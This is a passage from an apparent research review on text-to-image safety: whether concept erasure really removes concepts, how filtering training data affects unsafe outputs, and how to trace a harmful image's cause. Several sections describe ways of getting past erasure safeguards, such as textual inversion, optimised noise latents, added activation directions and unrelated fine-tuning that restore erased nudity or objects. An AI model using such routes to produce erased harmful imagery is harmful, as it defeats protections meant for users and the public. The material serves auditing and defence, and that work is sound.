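This alone proves little, because a search with enough freedom might find a freakish array that forces a network to output almost anything. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore checked whether each latent was one that random sampling might plausibly have produced. They calculated its negative log-likelihood, which for a latent of 16,384 numbers is:

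negative log-likelihood = 8,192 × log(2π) + (sum of the squared numbers) ÷ 2

Genuine noise gives a value of about 23,250, typically within 90 or so. A lower value means a more likely latent, but what matters is how close the value is to that of genuine noise. An array of zeros scores about 15,000 and gives a poor picture, because the model never received anything like it during training.

The researchers measured this closeness with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far one set of values has to shift to match another. They did the same for everyday photographs that did not show the erased concept, and divided:

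relative distance = distance of erased-concept latents from genuine noise ÷ distance of everyday-photo latents from genuine noise

If the distances were 300 for churches and 150 for everyday photographs, the relative distance would be 2. A relative distance near 1 means that the erased pictures come from noise about as ordinary as the noise behind any other picture. The model could then plausibly generate them on its own, which suggests that it still has the ability. If the relative distance is very high, only very unusual noise produces a church, so the reproduction may be an artifact of the search. The paper's example of successful forgetting has a relative distance of 43.

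No erased model came close to that in the main test. The highest score was about 2.5, for parachutes erased with ESD. For churches, the model erased with ESD scored 2.00, while the original model scored 2.06. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the concepts remain in the models and that existing methods mainly break the link between the text and the concept.

They also found that each picture has many such latents. For five pictures of each concept, they recovered at least ten well-separated latents per picture. A developer who blocked one would still have to block the others.

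### What the measure can miss

The formula for likelihood does not depend on how the numbers in a latent are arranged, and neither does the test that Liu and colleagues applied to SAGE's noise latents. A latent containing the faint outline of a church could therefore look ordinary.

Dividing by the result for everyday photographs causes another problem, because an edit that makes a model invert every picture poorly increases both distances and can leave the ratio low. This seems to have happened in a model edited with a method called EraseDiff to remove nudity. Its latents for the erased pictures were more than five times as far from genuine noise as the original model's, and its latents for everyday photographs were nearly fourteen times as far. Its relative distance was only 0.54, compared with 1.37 for the original model.

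General damage to the model explains that score better than the literal reading, that nudity was easier to reach after erasure than before. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) found that a model edited with the same method had an FID of about 233 on ordinary captions, compared with 17 for the original model.

The close match between the erased and original models' scores is also ambiguous. Erasure may have left the concept untouched, or inversion may reproduce a picture about equally well whether or not the model has stored the concept.

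Rusanovsky and colleagues tested for this by cutting a picture of a church into small squares and shuffling them. The erased model reproduced the shuffled picture much less accurately, and the picture's latent had a negative log-likelihood of 23,890, about seven standard deviations above the average for genuine noise. The method therefore responds when a picture is unlike anything the model normally draws. But a shuffled picture is far stranger than an unfamiliar building, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a model that had never learned churches but could draw everything else.

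### Whether the input supplies the content

A noise latent has the same number of values as the compressed version of the finished picture, so in principle it could describe the whole picture, and the network would do little more than decode the latent.

In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied inversion to a network with random weights, which had learned no concepts, and it still reproduced recognisable pictures. Reproducing a picture therefore does not prove that a model has stored knowledge of what it shows. Partway through the process, the random network's latents had much smaller values than real noisy pictures have at the same stage. The researchers added a penalty for these small values, which greatly reduced the quality of the random network's reproductions. With the penalty in place, models with churches erased still reproduced them in 78% to 94% of cases, depending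 on the erasure method.

This makes it less likely that the latent alone produced the church, but a random network is a weak comparison. It hasn't learned walls, windows or sky any more than churches, whereas an erased model still has all the parts needed to assemble a church. A better comparison would be a model trained on everything except churches.

In textual inversion, the input is less able to supply the content, since 768 numbers can't describe a set of pictures in any detail. They might still describe how to combine things the model can already draw. As with the half-puppy, half-skunk, the model might use a suitable vector to draw a church by combining a tower, a roof and some stained glass.

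Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found that textual inversion could bring concepts back after any of seven erasure methods. To test whether it could also produce concepts that a model had never learned, they trained two small models on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one without zeros. Textual inversion produced noticeably worse zeros with the second model. On Stable Diffusion, it worked well for two film characters who appeared often in the training data, but much worse for one who was rare and one from a film released after the data was collected.

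These controls support the view that textual inversion mostly finds what a model has already stored. But the results are sample pictures with no success rates, and they show textual inversion working less well without stored concepts, not failing completely. We can't tell how much of UCE's 71.2% would remain if the model had never learned the objects.

Pham and colleagues also found that a vector learned on a model from which a concept had been erased could make the original model generate that concept. This suggests the vector uses something both models have, rather than a quirk introduced by the erasure.

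The same objection applies to a more recent audit, which intervenes inside the backbone. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the original model's activations for matched prompts, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene. They used the difference to build a fixed direction for "cat" and added it to the erased model's activations. As a control, they added a random direction built from the same values. For cats erased with UCE, a detector found a cat in 76% of the pictures made with the real direction and in none of those made with the random one.

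The control shows that a random disturbance doesn't make the erased model draw the cat again. But the direction carries information about cats from a model that can draw them, so the cat may have come from the direction rather than from anything the erased model retained. In another test, adding a direction could produce its concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open how much the erased model has retained.

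The 76% is probably too high as well, because they ran two versions of the audit and reported the better result for each combination of concept and erasure method. When they fixed the procedure in advance and generated new pictures, the detector found a cat in only 7 of 48, compared with none for the random direction.

In the audit, some concepts also seemed to return more easily than others. Objects and nudity returned in 26 of the 28 combinations tested, but art styles and copyrighted characters or logos returned in only 14 of 39. This gap may mean that the direction doesn't supply all the content, but the detectors also differ between these groups, and a style may be harder to describe with the few dozen features the audit uses. Nudity returned with all five erasure methods tested on it, so the results for harmless objects may be a reasonable guide to at least one harmful concept.

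Lu and colleagues' use of added noise best answers the objection, because random noise contains no information about churches or parachutes. Choosing the best of 24 pictures helps, but it can't create an object that none of them contains. The objects that raise UCE's recognition rate from 4.4% to 21.9% must therefore come from the weights.

The evidence that the erased concept is still stored in the model is therefore strong for UCE and ESD but much weaker for STEREO. Adding noise brought back almost none of the objects STEREO had erased. When STEREO was given partly generated images to finish, erased objects returned most often when the original model had already completed a fifth of the generation process.

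### Concepts that return with further training

Those probes do not change the erased model's weights, but people who download an open model often train it further, for example to draw a particular person or product. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, report that this training can weaken or even reverse an erasure. They focus mainly on training unrelated to the erased concept. If a model that had churches erased can draw them again after training on pictures of a dog, it did not learn churches from those pictures. They propose that developers test whether an erasure survives such training, as well as whether it works at first and leaves other concepts intact.

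Polowczyk and colleagues instead retrained erased models on a few pictures of the missing concept. Some models recovered it quickly and others slowly, which they call short-term and long-term forgetting. Because the pictures themselves show the concept, recovery alone is weak evidence that a model had kept it. The speed of recovery is more informative, because a model that needs only brief retraining has probably kept most of the concept, while one that needs long training may be learning it again from scratch.

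Learning speed can also be misleading when the edit has damaged the whole model. Some of the slowest models in Polowczyk and colleagues' study drew ordinary scenes very badly and might be slow to learn any concept.

Some newer erasure methods try to close the routes that don't depend on text. *VisualErase* (2026) argues that defences built around prompts and embeddings leave these routes open, and that a robust method has to change how the picture develops during denoising.

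## What remains after unsafe images are removed from the training data

Concept erasure starts with a model that has already learned the concept. A developer could instead remove unsafe pictures from the data before training. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on datasets that differed in size and in their share of unsafe pictures. Training on cleaner data led to fewer unsafe pictures, but even when the data contained no pictures that the filter had flagged, about one in six pictures generated in testing was unsafe.

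### Separating the share of unsafe pictures from their number

The training data consisted of 7.94 million AI-generated pictures with captions. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that checks pictures against a safety policy, flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.21%. The image model, PRX, has 1.2 billion weights in its backbone and uses the text encoder T5-Gemma, which stayed fixed during training.

The number of unsafe pictures in a data set normally rises with their share, so Friedrich and colleagues used two comparisons to separate them. In one, they kept the share at 1.21% and cut the data to 1 million or 100,000 pictures. In the other, they put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a set of 1 million, which raised their share to 9.6%. They also made full-size sets with shares of 5% and 9.6% by repeating the flagged pictures.

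Each model then made 10,000 pictures, using 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 prompts that covered nine kinds of harm. LlavaGuard judged the results.

| Training pictures | Share flagged | Number flagged, with repeats | Unsafe rate, all prompts | Safe prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 7.94 million | 1.21% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
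| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 1.21% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| 100,000 | 1.21% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |

The share of unsafe images in the training data affected the rate of unsafe outputs more than their number did. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, the rate was 20.6% for the large training set and 26.2% for the small one. At a constant share of 1.21%, cutting the training set from 7.94 million images to 1 million raised the rate only slightly, and the increase could easily be chance. Cutting it to 100,000 clearly raised the rate, perhaps because the data had too little variety.

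The researchers acknowledge that this comparison does not separate the share of unsafe pictures in the training data from the model's total exposure to them. Every model trained on 25.6 million pictures, counting repeats, which meant about 3 passes over the large set or 26 over the 1-million set. A larger share of unsafe pictures therefore also meant more exposure to them. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained a model on data with a share of 0.6% and then continued for twice as long. Its unsafe rate stayed within half a percentage point of 18.4%, whereas doubling the share raised the rate by 1.6 points. This is a single run, but it suggests that the share matters more than the exposure.

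Friedrich and colleagues summarise the results with a curve that levels off:

unsafe rate = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 ÷ (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

Here p is the percentage of flagged pictures. When p is 1.2, the fraction is one half and the curve gives 21.9%. As p increases, the curve approaches 27.2%. The researchers infer that data with its natural share of unsafe pictures already causes half of the possible increase. That estimate is probably a little high, because the measured rate at full size was 20.6% and the result from the 100,000-picture set raises the curve at that point.

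They also trained five models on the clean data (0% unsafe images) and five on the original data (1.21%), and generated five sets of pictures from each model. All 25 unsafe rates for the clean data (11.4% to 20.1%) were lower than all 25 for the original data (20.6% to 22.9%). Some of these figures may be copying errors, because the first row of the published table is identical to the first column for both kinds of data. The two ranges still don't overlap without that row and column.

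### Why safe prompts showed no effect

On safe prompts, every model had an unsafe rate of about 1%, with no upward trend. This is likely because a text-to-image model learns which pictures go with which captions. AI models had written detailed captions for much of this data, so the captions of unsafe pictures probably described what was unsafe about them. Training on those pictures would then mainly change what the model draws for similar descriptions and have little effect on safe prompts, such as a request for a bowl of fruit.

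The extra unsafe images generated therefore seem to result mostly from the fact that a model trained on more unsafe images was better at drawing what a harmful prompt described.

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that ordinary users don't see the effects of unsafe training data, but this may not hold for data from the web. Web captions are often poor, and a harmless word can appear in the captions of many unsafe pictures, as "Japanese" did in Stable Diffusion's training data. Their test is also too small to detect a slight effect, since each model produced only 5 to 15 flagged pictures from the 1,000 safe prompts.

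### Unsafe pictures that the filter missed

The 16.6% is harder to explain. The next table gives the unsafe rates of models trained without any of the images the filter flagged. Each rate comes from a single training run.

| Filter and data | Text encoder | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, 7.85 million pictures | T5-Gemma | 16.6% |
| Same, with a backbone three times larger | T5-Gemma | 16.3% |
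| LlavaGuard, 769,000 pictures | T5-Gemma | 15.3% |
| Four classifiers, 6.69 million pictures | T5-Gemma | 13.6% |
| Four classifiers, 769,000 pictures | T5-Gemma | 13.8% |
| LlavaGuard, 1.49 million real photographs | T5-Gemma | 23.1% |
| LlavaGuard, 7.85 million pictures | CLIP | 14.7% |
| LlavaGuard, 7.85 million pictures | SafeCLIP | 9.6% |

The simplest explanation is that LlavaGuard missed some unsafe pictures. Friedrich and colleagues ran three other safety classifiers on the 7.85 million pictures it had passed, and 1.0% of the pictures were flagged by at least two of the three. The researchers consider this far too little to explain the unsafe rate. But missed pictures could account for a few points of it, because 1.0% is almost as large as the original unsafe share of 1.21%, which raised the rate by four points.

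The stricter filter kept a picture only if all four classifiers labelled it safe. This removed another 14.7% of the data, and the unsafe rate fell by three points at full size and by 1.5 points with 769,000 pictures. These drops are uncertain, because repeated runs on the same clean data varied by more than that. Most of the unsafe rate remained, and labelling errors could explain it only if all four classifiers had failed to flag many of the same unsafe pictures.

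Training on real photographs gave a rate of 23.1%, so the problem is not limited to AI-generated training data. The photographs may have raised the rate because they show more bodies, injuries and weapons in harmless settings. LlavaGuard may also have missed more unsafe pictures among them. The four classifiers together flagged 6.1% of the photographs, but the researchers did not train a model on the photographs that none of them flagged.

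### Safe pictures that the classifier flags

Errors in judging the generated images may matter more. For the same clean model, the four classifiers gave rates of unsafe images ranging from 9.2% to 19.3%, although with every classifier the rate rose with the share of unsafe training images.

The clean model's unsafe rate also fell during training. After a quarter of the training, it was 33.5% in one run and 28.8% in another, nearly identical to the rates for models trained on the original data. By the end, it was 15.6% in both clean runs. A partly trained model is unlikely to be better than a finished one at drawing harmful scenes, so many of the early pictures were probably malformed bodies or blurry shapes that LlavaGuard misclassified as nudity or gore. Friedrich and colleagues saw something similar in another experiment, where too much further training filled one model's pictures with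 artifacts that the classifier flagged.

If the finished model still draws some malformed bodies when prompted for nudity or violence, part of the 16.6% is the same kind of error. The low rate on safe prompts doesn't rule this out, because those prompts are less likely to produce anything resembling a naked or injured body. People could settle the question by looking at a sample of the flagged pictures.

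### A safer text encoder

T5-Gemma learned from its own large collection of text, which the researchers did not filter, so it can represent harmful requests even if the backbone has never trained on a harmful image. To test T5-Gemma's contribution, the researchers replaced it with CLIP or SafeCLIP and retrained the backbone.

In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) made the safer encoder by training CLIP to ignore the harmful part of its input. They used a language model to turn ordinary captions into unsafe ones and generated an unsafe picture for each, which gave them 165,000 matched sets of safe and unsafe captions and pictures. Training then moved the vector for each unsafe caption towards the original vector for its safe version, and kept the vectors for safe captions close to where they had been so that the encoder would still work with an existing backbone.

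When Poppi and colleagues used this encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the unsafe rate on I2P, a set of prompts written by real users, fell from 35.7% to 22.2%. It fell much further, from 26.2% to 3.6%, on prompts made in the same way as the training captions. Safety training can also damage an encoder's other abilities. According to *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025), earlier methods do this damage by pushing each unsafe concept towards a fixed safe target, and choosing the closest safe alternative does less harm.

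In the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, the fairest comparison is between SafeCLIP and ordinary CLIP, which have the same design. With no unsafe images in the training data, the unsafe rate was 14.7% with CLIP and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, and measured picture quality was almost the same. The rate was lower with SafeCLIP by all four classifiers' measurements. Including unsafe images at their original share still raised the SafeCLIP rate to 13.0%.

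The encoder affects how often harmful requests succeed, but this doesn't mean it stores harmful pictures. SafeCLIP is in effect designed to misread harmful requests, so the backbone receives fewer instructions to draw something harmful.

The researchers also tried to remove harmful meaning directly. They averaged T5-Gemma's vectors for 400 harmful prompts and for 400 safe ones, took the difference as an "unsafe direction", and subtracted that direction from new prompts:

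new vector = old vector − (length along the unsafe direction × unsafe direction)

The unsafe direction in this test is a vector of length one. The test used 256 prompts with 16 seeds each. The unsafe rate was 15.6% with no direction removed, 16.8% with the unsafe direction removed and 15.4% with a random direction removed. These differences are within the margin of error.

This rules out only the simplest way the encoder could be responsible. Park and colleagues needed about 187 directions to describe how harmful terms vary in CLIP's embedding space. If T5-Gemma is similar, removing one average direction would leave most of the harmful meaning in place.

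### Harmful pictures from harmless parts

Friedrich and colleagues attribute the remaining unsafe pictures to the generative backbone's ability to combine harmless things it has learned. A model that has seen bodies, bare arms and swimwear might be able to draw a nude figure without having seen one. They infer this mainly by elimination, because stricter filtering, real photographs and removing the unsafe direction all failed to get rid of the unsafe pictures. As shown above, none of these tests fully rules out the alternative explanation it addresses. Pretrained vision networks, which had learned from other pictures, also guided the backbone during training. They probably can't supply a harmful scene by themselves, but the experiment doesn't test their influence.

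There is better evidence that diffusion models can combine familiar parts in general. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small models on simple shapes, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. With eight colours and four shapes, models trained on three quarters of the combinations drew all the others correctly. Adding new combinations to the training data helped more than adding pictures of the same ones. The detailed captions in *No Safe Dose* may also have helped its models combine concepts, because *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) found that models do this better when training gives them complete information about each part.

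The models were much worse at going beyond their training data. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, they could draw circles with a radius of up to 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. Some combinations failed too. When Sethi and colleagues asked for an unseen combination of shape and number, the objects often ran together and the shape was correct only 10% of the time. If photographs work in a similar way, a model could probably put a familiar injury on a familiar body, but would have difficulty producing an injury unlike anything in its training data.

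The results for different kinds of harm partly fit the idea that a model can assemble harmful pictures from safe ones. If it can, unsafe training examples should matter least when the safe pictures already contain the necessary parts. Weapons appeared in 37.5% of the flagged training pictures, yet raising the share of flagged pictures from 0% to 9.6% increased the rate of unsafe weapon pictures by only 0.8 points. The safe data may already have contained plenty of swords and guns in other settings. The same change raised nudity from 2.7% to 5.1% of all generated pictures, which suggests that unsafe examples matter more when the detail is specific and the filter removes most pictures that show it.

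Concepts that are harmless separately can also be offensive or dangerous together. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang et al., 2026) tested 13 models with such pairs and found that models that followed prompts more faithfully tended to produce more harmful combinations. Each object in these pictures is harmless, and the harm comes from what the combination means to viewers. To produce nudity or gore, by contrast, a model has to draw the harmful content itself, so this audit supports the conclusion about the backbone only indirectly.

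A more direct test would remove harmless pictures of swimwear and bare skin from the clean data. If these pictures help a model draw nudity, removing them should reduce nudity further, while removing an equal number of unrelated pictures should not. An extreme version of this seems to work, since Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, note that a model trained without pictures of people could not draw people.

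### More training on safe pictures

Developers usually train a model further after the long first stage, often on a small set of attractive pictures. Friedrich and colleagues did this with about 3,100 pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe. The unsafe rate rose for every model. The clean model's rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, close to the 25.5% that the model trained on 5% unsafe pictures had before further training. Cleaner data still helped, but the gap in unsafe rates between the cleanest and least clean models narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points.

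The models were trained on each of the new pictures roughly 1,600 times, so some of the increase could be damage from overtraining. The same schedule caused the artifacts mentioned earlier when the researchers used it with SafeCLIP. A much shorter schedule still raised the rate from 15.8% to 24.5% with T5-Gemma and from 9.2% to 18.6% with SafeCLIP. The similar increases suggest that the cause is in the backbone. One plausible reason is that training on attractive pictures makes all the model's images clearer and more realistic, including those for harmful prompts.

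Studies of models with safety edits have reported similar increases. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) took a model from which ESD had removed nudity and trained it further on harmless Pokémon pictures. The share of its pictures that were unsafe rose from 9.2% to 13.6%. *Unstable Unlearning*, by Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), found that training on seemingly unrelated pictures could bring erased concepts back. Both studies describe this as a model relearning what an edit had suppressed.

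That explanation can't account for the clean model, which had no edit to undo and had never trained on flagged pictures. So an increase in unsafe pictures after harmless training doesn't by itself show that a suppressed concept has returned. Kim and colleagues have another reason to think one did, because nudity reappeared in the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned the Pokémon style. Li and colleagues propose testing whether an erasure survives unrelated training. Their test would be more informative if researchers also gave the same training to a model that had never learned the concept.

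### Twelve models over four years

Friedrich and colleagues also measured how often 12 text-to-image models, released over more than four years, produced unsafe images, and found that newer models tended to produce more. The rate of images showing nudity stayed roughly level, while the rate of images showing self-harm increased. This would make sense if developers had filtered sexual images carefully and paid less attention to other kinds of harm.

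The trend doesn't show that developers have become careless. These models differ in their data, encoders, design and later training, and better comprehension alone can raise the unsafe rate. The researchers point out that greater realism can also raise it, and that a company may define unsafe content more narrowly than their classifiers do. Friedrich works for one such company, Black Forest Labs, which develops FLUX. Model size seems a less likely cause, at least at small scale, since tripling PRX's backbone barely changed its unsafe rate.

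### What it means for a concept to be stored

Latent exploitation assumes that the model has stored a harmful concept that an input can reach. The most natural explanation is that the model saw examples of the concept in training and kept what they had in common. The increase from 16.6% to 26.4% fits this explanation. The 16.6% suggests that a model may also be able to produce harmful content it has never seen, by combining things it has seen. It is uncertain how much of the 16.6% comes from such combinations, because some pictures may have been misjudged.

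If the model creates a harmful image by combining harmless parts, no single stored item corresponds to the harm. When Friedrich and colleagues gave the clean model 256 prompts with 16 seeds each, 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture, 40% produced one with some seeds, and 2% produced one every time. For the 40%, the weights and prompt stayed the same, and the picture's safety depended on the noise latent. A developer could prevent these combinations by removing the parts, but the model needs bodies and bare skin for beach scenes, sports and medical drawings.

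The clean models would also help researchers interpret probes of erased models. Textual inversion and added noise can bring back a concept after erasure, but researchers had no comparison model that had learned nearly everything except that concept. The models trained on filtered data come close to this for nudity, and researchers can request access to them. If a learned vector produced nudity almost as easily from the clean model as from an erased one, its success with the erased model would be weak evidence that the erasure had left the concept in place.

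## How to find the cause of a harmful image

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing large numbers of pictures. Somebody with a single harmful picture can also investigate its cause by generating it again with one thing changed. This requires an open model and the picture's prompt, seed and settings.

### Five tests

Rewording the prompt while keeping the same seed shows whether the harm depends on particular words. If the model misread the prompt, a wording that rules out the wrong reading should remove the harm. If the harm came from a string fitted to the model, removing that string should remove the harm, but rewording the readable part of the prompt should change little. If the model followed a harmful request, the harm should remain under any rewording that keeps the request.

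The tester has to compare the original and reworded prompts over many seeds and count how often the harmful detail appears with each. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that in pilot experiments with Stable Diffusion, even minor changes to the input gave significantly different pictures. In a single pair of pictures, a harmful detail might therefore disappear after a rewording only because everything else in the picture changed too.

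Running the same prompt with 100 different seeds shows how often it produces harmful images. If only one image is harmful, the harm depends heavily on the noise latent, and somebody may have chosen that latent because it produces the harm. A high rate means that the text produces the harm with ordinary noise, which is compatible with all three explanations. If 62 of the 100 images are harmful, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Even if none are harmful, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

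Running the model with an empty prompt and the same seed shows what it draws without guidance from the text. If the harmful content still appears, the prompt was not needed to produce it, and the likely sources are the noise latent and the model's training. If the content disappears, the prompt contributed to it, but this test doesn't show whether the model misread the prompt, followed it as written, or responded to a string optimized to produce such content.

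The tester can also swap the text embeddings of a harmful run and a harmless one that used a different prompt and seed, leaving each noise latent in place. If the harm moves with the embedding, it came from the text, and if it stays with the noise latent, it came from the noise. If neither new pair produces a harmful image, the harm required the original combination of embedding and noise latent.

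Swapping the whole embedding gives the same result as typing in the other prompt, so it can't show which part of the text was responsible. To find that part, the tester has to swap only some of the vectors. If the model misread a phrase, or somebody fitted a string to the model, putting the vectors for that phrase or string into the harmless run should make it produce a harmful image.

A tester can also change the embedding in only some of the backbone's layers. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, did this for harmless concepts. To remove an artist's style, they started from the same noise and gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the artist's name, while the other layers received the original prompt. Changing three of SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers was enough to remove a style, and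 changing five was enough to remove an object. In DeepFloyd, the layers that mattered depended on the prompt, so a tester could not assume that the layers found for one prompt would work for another.

Newer models require changes to the method. *Padding Tone* (2025) found that in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the padding tokens that fill out a short prompt carry meaningful information during generation, so exchanging only the vectors for the words could miss part of the prompt's meaning. FLUX also updates its text vectors inside the backbone. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, dealt with this by running FLUX on two prompts and copying the text vectors from one run into selected blocks of the other. Their prompts included nudity and gore as well as harmless content. In PixArt-α, another recent model, they removed the styles of about 80% of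 the artists they tested by changing the prompt in just four blocks.

In the last test, which doesn't use the model, the tester shows the prompt to people who haven't seen the picture and asks what they would expect the picture to show. If the prompt is an odd string, the group should include people who know the languages it might come from. If most of them expect the harmful content, the model complied. If hardly any do, the model either misread the prompt or responded to a fitted string, and the other tests are needed to tell which.

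### An unwanted umbrella

This example and its counts are invented. A developer wants its model never to draw umbrellas, which stand in here for harmful content. A user types "A cloudy beach where nobody needs shade, torvelin", and the picture contains an umbrella.

The model may have responded to "shade" but not to "nobody needs". "Torvelin" may be a string that a program found by searching for vectors that produce umbrellas, or it may be a dialect word for a parasol, in which case the user asked for one.

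The developer runs several versions of the prompt with the same 100 seeds. One replaces the first part with "A beach under thick cloud", which keeps the meaning but drops the word "shade". Another uses this new wording but keeps the original run's vectors for "torvelin" and everything after it. The developer also asks 100 people who know the relevant dialects what they would expect to see. The table gives four possible sets of results.

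| Invented test: umbrellas in 100 pictures | Misinterpretation | Latent exploitation | Compliance | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| First part reworded | 1 | 60 | 63 | 41 |
| "Torvelin" removed | 61 | 2 | 1 | 35 |
| Both changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First part reworded, original vectors from "torvelin" onward | 18 | 59 | 61 | 49 |
| Empty prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
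| People who expect an umbrella, out of 100 | 4 | 3 | 91 | 5 |

In the misinterpretation column, the umbrellas disappear when the developer rewords "shade", and removing the string makes no difference. Copying the vectors brings some umbrellas back, because in CLIP the vectors for the tokens after "shade" still carry some of its meaning.

The picture counts are nearly the same in the latent exploitation and compliance columns. Only the people's answers distinguish the two, since 91 of 100 recognised "torvelin" as a request for a parasol. Testing the prompt on a model with a separately trained encoder would be a further check.

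In the mixture column, the phrase and the string both contribute. The string produces umbrellas in 41% of pictures without the phrase, and the phrase produces them in 35% without the string. If the two work independently, 38% of pictures (0.59 × 0.65) should have no umbrella and 62% should have one, which matches what the developer found. Correcting the misreading alone would still leave umbrellas in 41% of pictures.

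The developer can also look up the original picture's seed in every row. If the umbrella is missing only in rows without "torvelin", the string is the more likely cause of that umbrella. This is weaker evidence than the counts, because any rewording can rearrange the picture.

### When the classifier miscounts

If a program counts the umbrellas, its errors can create a false pattern. Suppose it misses the umbrella in 20% of the pictures that have one and reports an umbrella in 10% of the pictures that have none. In a set of 100 pictures, a true count of 62 then becomes about 53, and a true count of zero becomes about 10. The developer might conclude that the model draws umbrellas even with an empty prompt.

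A tester who knows the error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)

For the original prompt, this gives (0.534 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70 = 0.62. The correction assumes that the error rates are the same for every version of the prompt, but they may differ because a rewording can change the style or quality of the pictures, and a classifier may label damaged pictures safe. People should therefore check a sample from each version, including pictures that the classifier passed.

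### Attention maps for each word

On an open model, a tester can also look inside the network while it generates the picture. Tang and colleagues' method, DAAM, shows which parts of a picture drew on which word. It uses the cross-attention weights, which the backbone computes anyway for each word and region. These weights come from layers that work at different resolutions, so the program first enlarges them all to the size of the picture. It then adds them up:

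heat for a word at one position = sum of that word's attention weights there, over all layers, attention heads and steps

An attention head is one of several sets of attention weights that a layer computes in parallel. The program turns the heat map into an outline by keeping every position whose value is at least, say, 40% of the map's highest.

Tang and colleagues tested the maps on Stable Diffusion 2.0 by comparing them with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in generated pictures. They scored each map by dividing the area it shared with the outline by the total area the two covered. For pictures made from ordinary captions, the average score was 64.8% for 80 common kinds of object. Programs trained specifically to outline those objects scored about 83%, and marking the whole picture as the object scored 20.4%. People also rated maps for other kinds of words, and the average ratings ranged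 from 3.4 to 4.2 out of 5, with numbers and adverbs rated lowest.

The maps can help diagnose some misreadings. Tang and colleagues made 1,000 pictures from prompts that named two objects, such as "a giraffe and a zebra". Both objects appeared in 52% of pictures when they were similar and in 61% when they were not. The maps for similar objects also overlapped about twice as much as those for dissimilar ones. At most 36% of the pictures were correct when the overlap was high, and more than 70% were correct when it was low. An adjective could also affect more than the noun it described. When the prompt described a rusty shovel in a clean shed, the map for "rusty" covered much of the picture, and the shed did not look clean.

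A map that places "red" over a pool of blood in a harmful image would suggest changing that word. To establish that the word caused the blood, the tester would still have to change it and see whether the blood disappeared, because the backbone could have used the word without needing it.

Researchers still use DAAM as a baseline, including in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026), which cautions that attention maps are not exact outlines of objects. DAAM also gives all attention heads equal weight, although some respond much more to a given concept than others. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) addresses this by selecting the relevant heads.

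A more serious problem is that the unwanted detail in a harmful picture may not correspond to any word in the prompt. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues studied details that prompts leave open, such as the gender of the person in "a photo of a person" (*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, 2026). They generated many pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, had a classifier label them, and tried to predict the labels from the activations at each layer. The predictions were generally more accurate after self-attention layers, where regions of the picture draw on one another, than after cross-attention layers.

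Adjusting only two to four self-attention layers reduced a measure of how far the gender mix was from its target from 0.564 to 0.087, which supports this result. DAAM reads only cross-attention, so it could easily miss the source of nudity or violence that the prompt did not specify.

*ConceptAttention*, by Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), can map where a concept appears in a picture even if the prompt doesn't mention it. In FLUX, it adds a vector for a word such as "blood" that takes information from the picture but passes none back, so the picture doesn't change. On photographs with one main object, the maps scored 71.0% on the same overlap measure, compared with 64.6% for DAAM on SDXL and 59.9% for FLUX's ordinary attention weights. A tester could use such a map to see where blood is forming in the picture, but not why the model is drawing it.

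### Pictures from the encoder's intermediate layers

If the model misread a prompt, the mistake may have occurred inside the text encoder. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) look for such mistakes by generating images from the encoder's intermediate layers. They take the vectors a chosen layer produces, apply the rescaling that normally follows the last layer, and pass them to the backbone. Repeating this at later layers produces a series of images that shows how the encoder's representation of the prompt develops.

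The experiments used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd, sampling every fourth layer with four seeds per prompt. In DeepFloyd, a single object usually appeared between layers 4 and 16 of 24, an object with a colour between layers 16 and 20, and two objects with different colours only after layer 20. Early layers often produced the right objects without the right relationship between them. For a cake on a cloud, one image from an early layer showed a cake decorated with a cloud.

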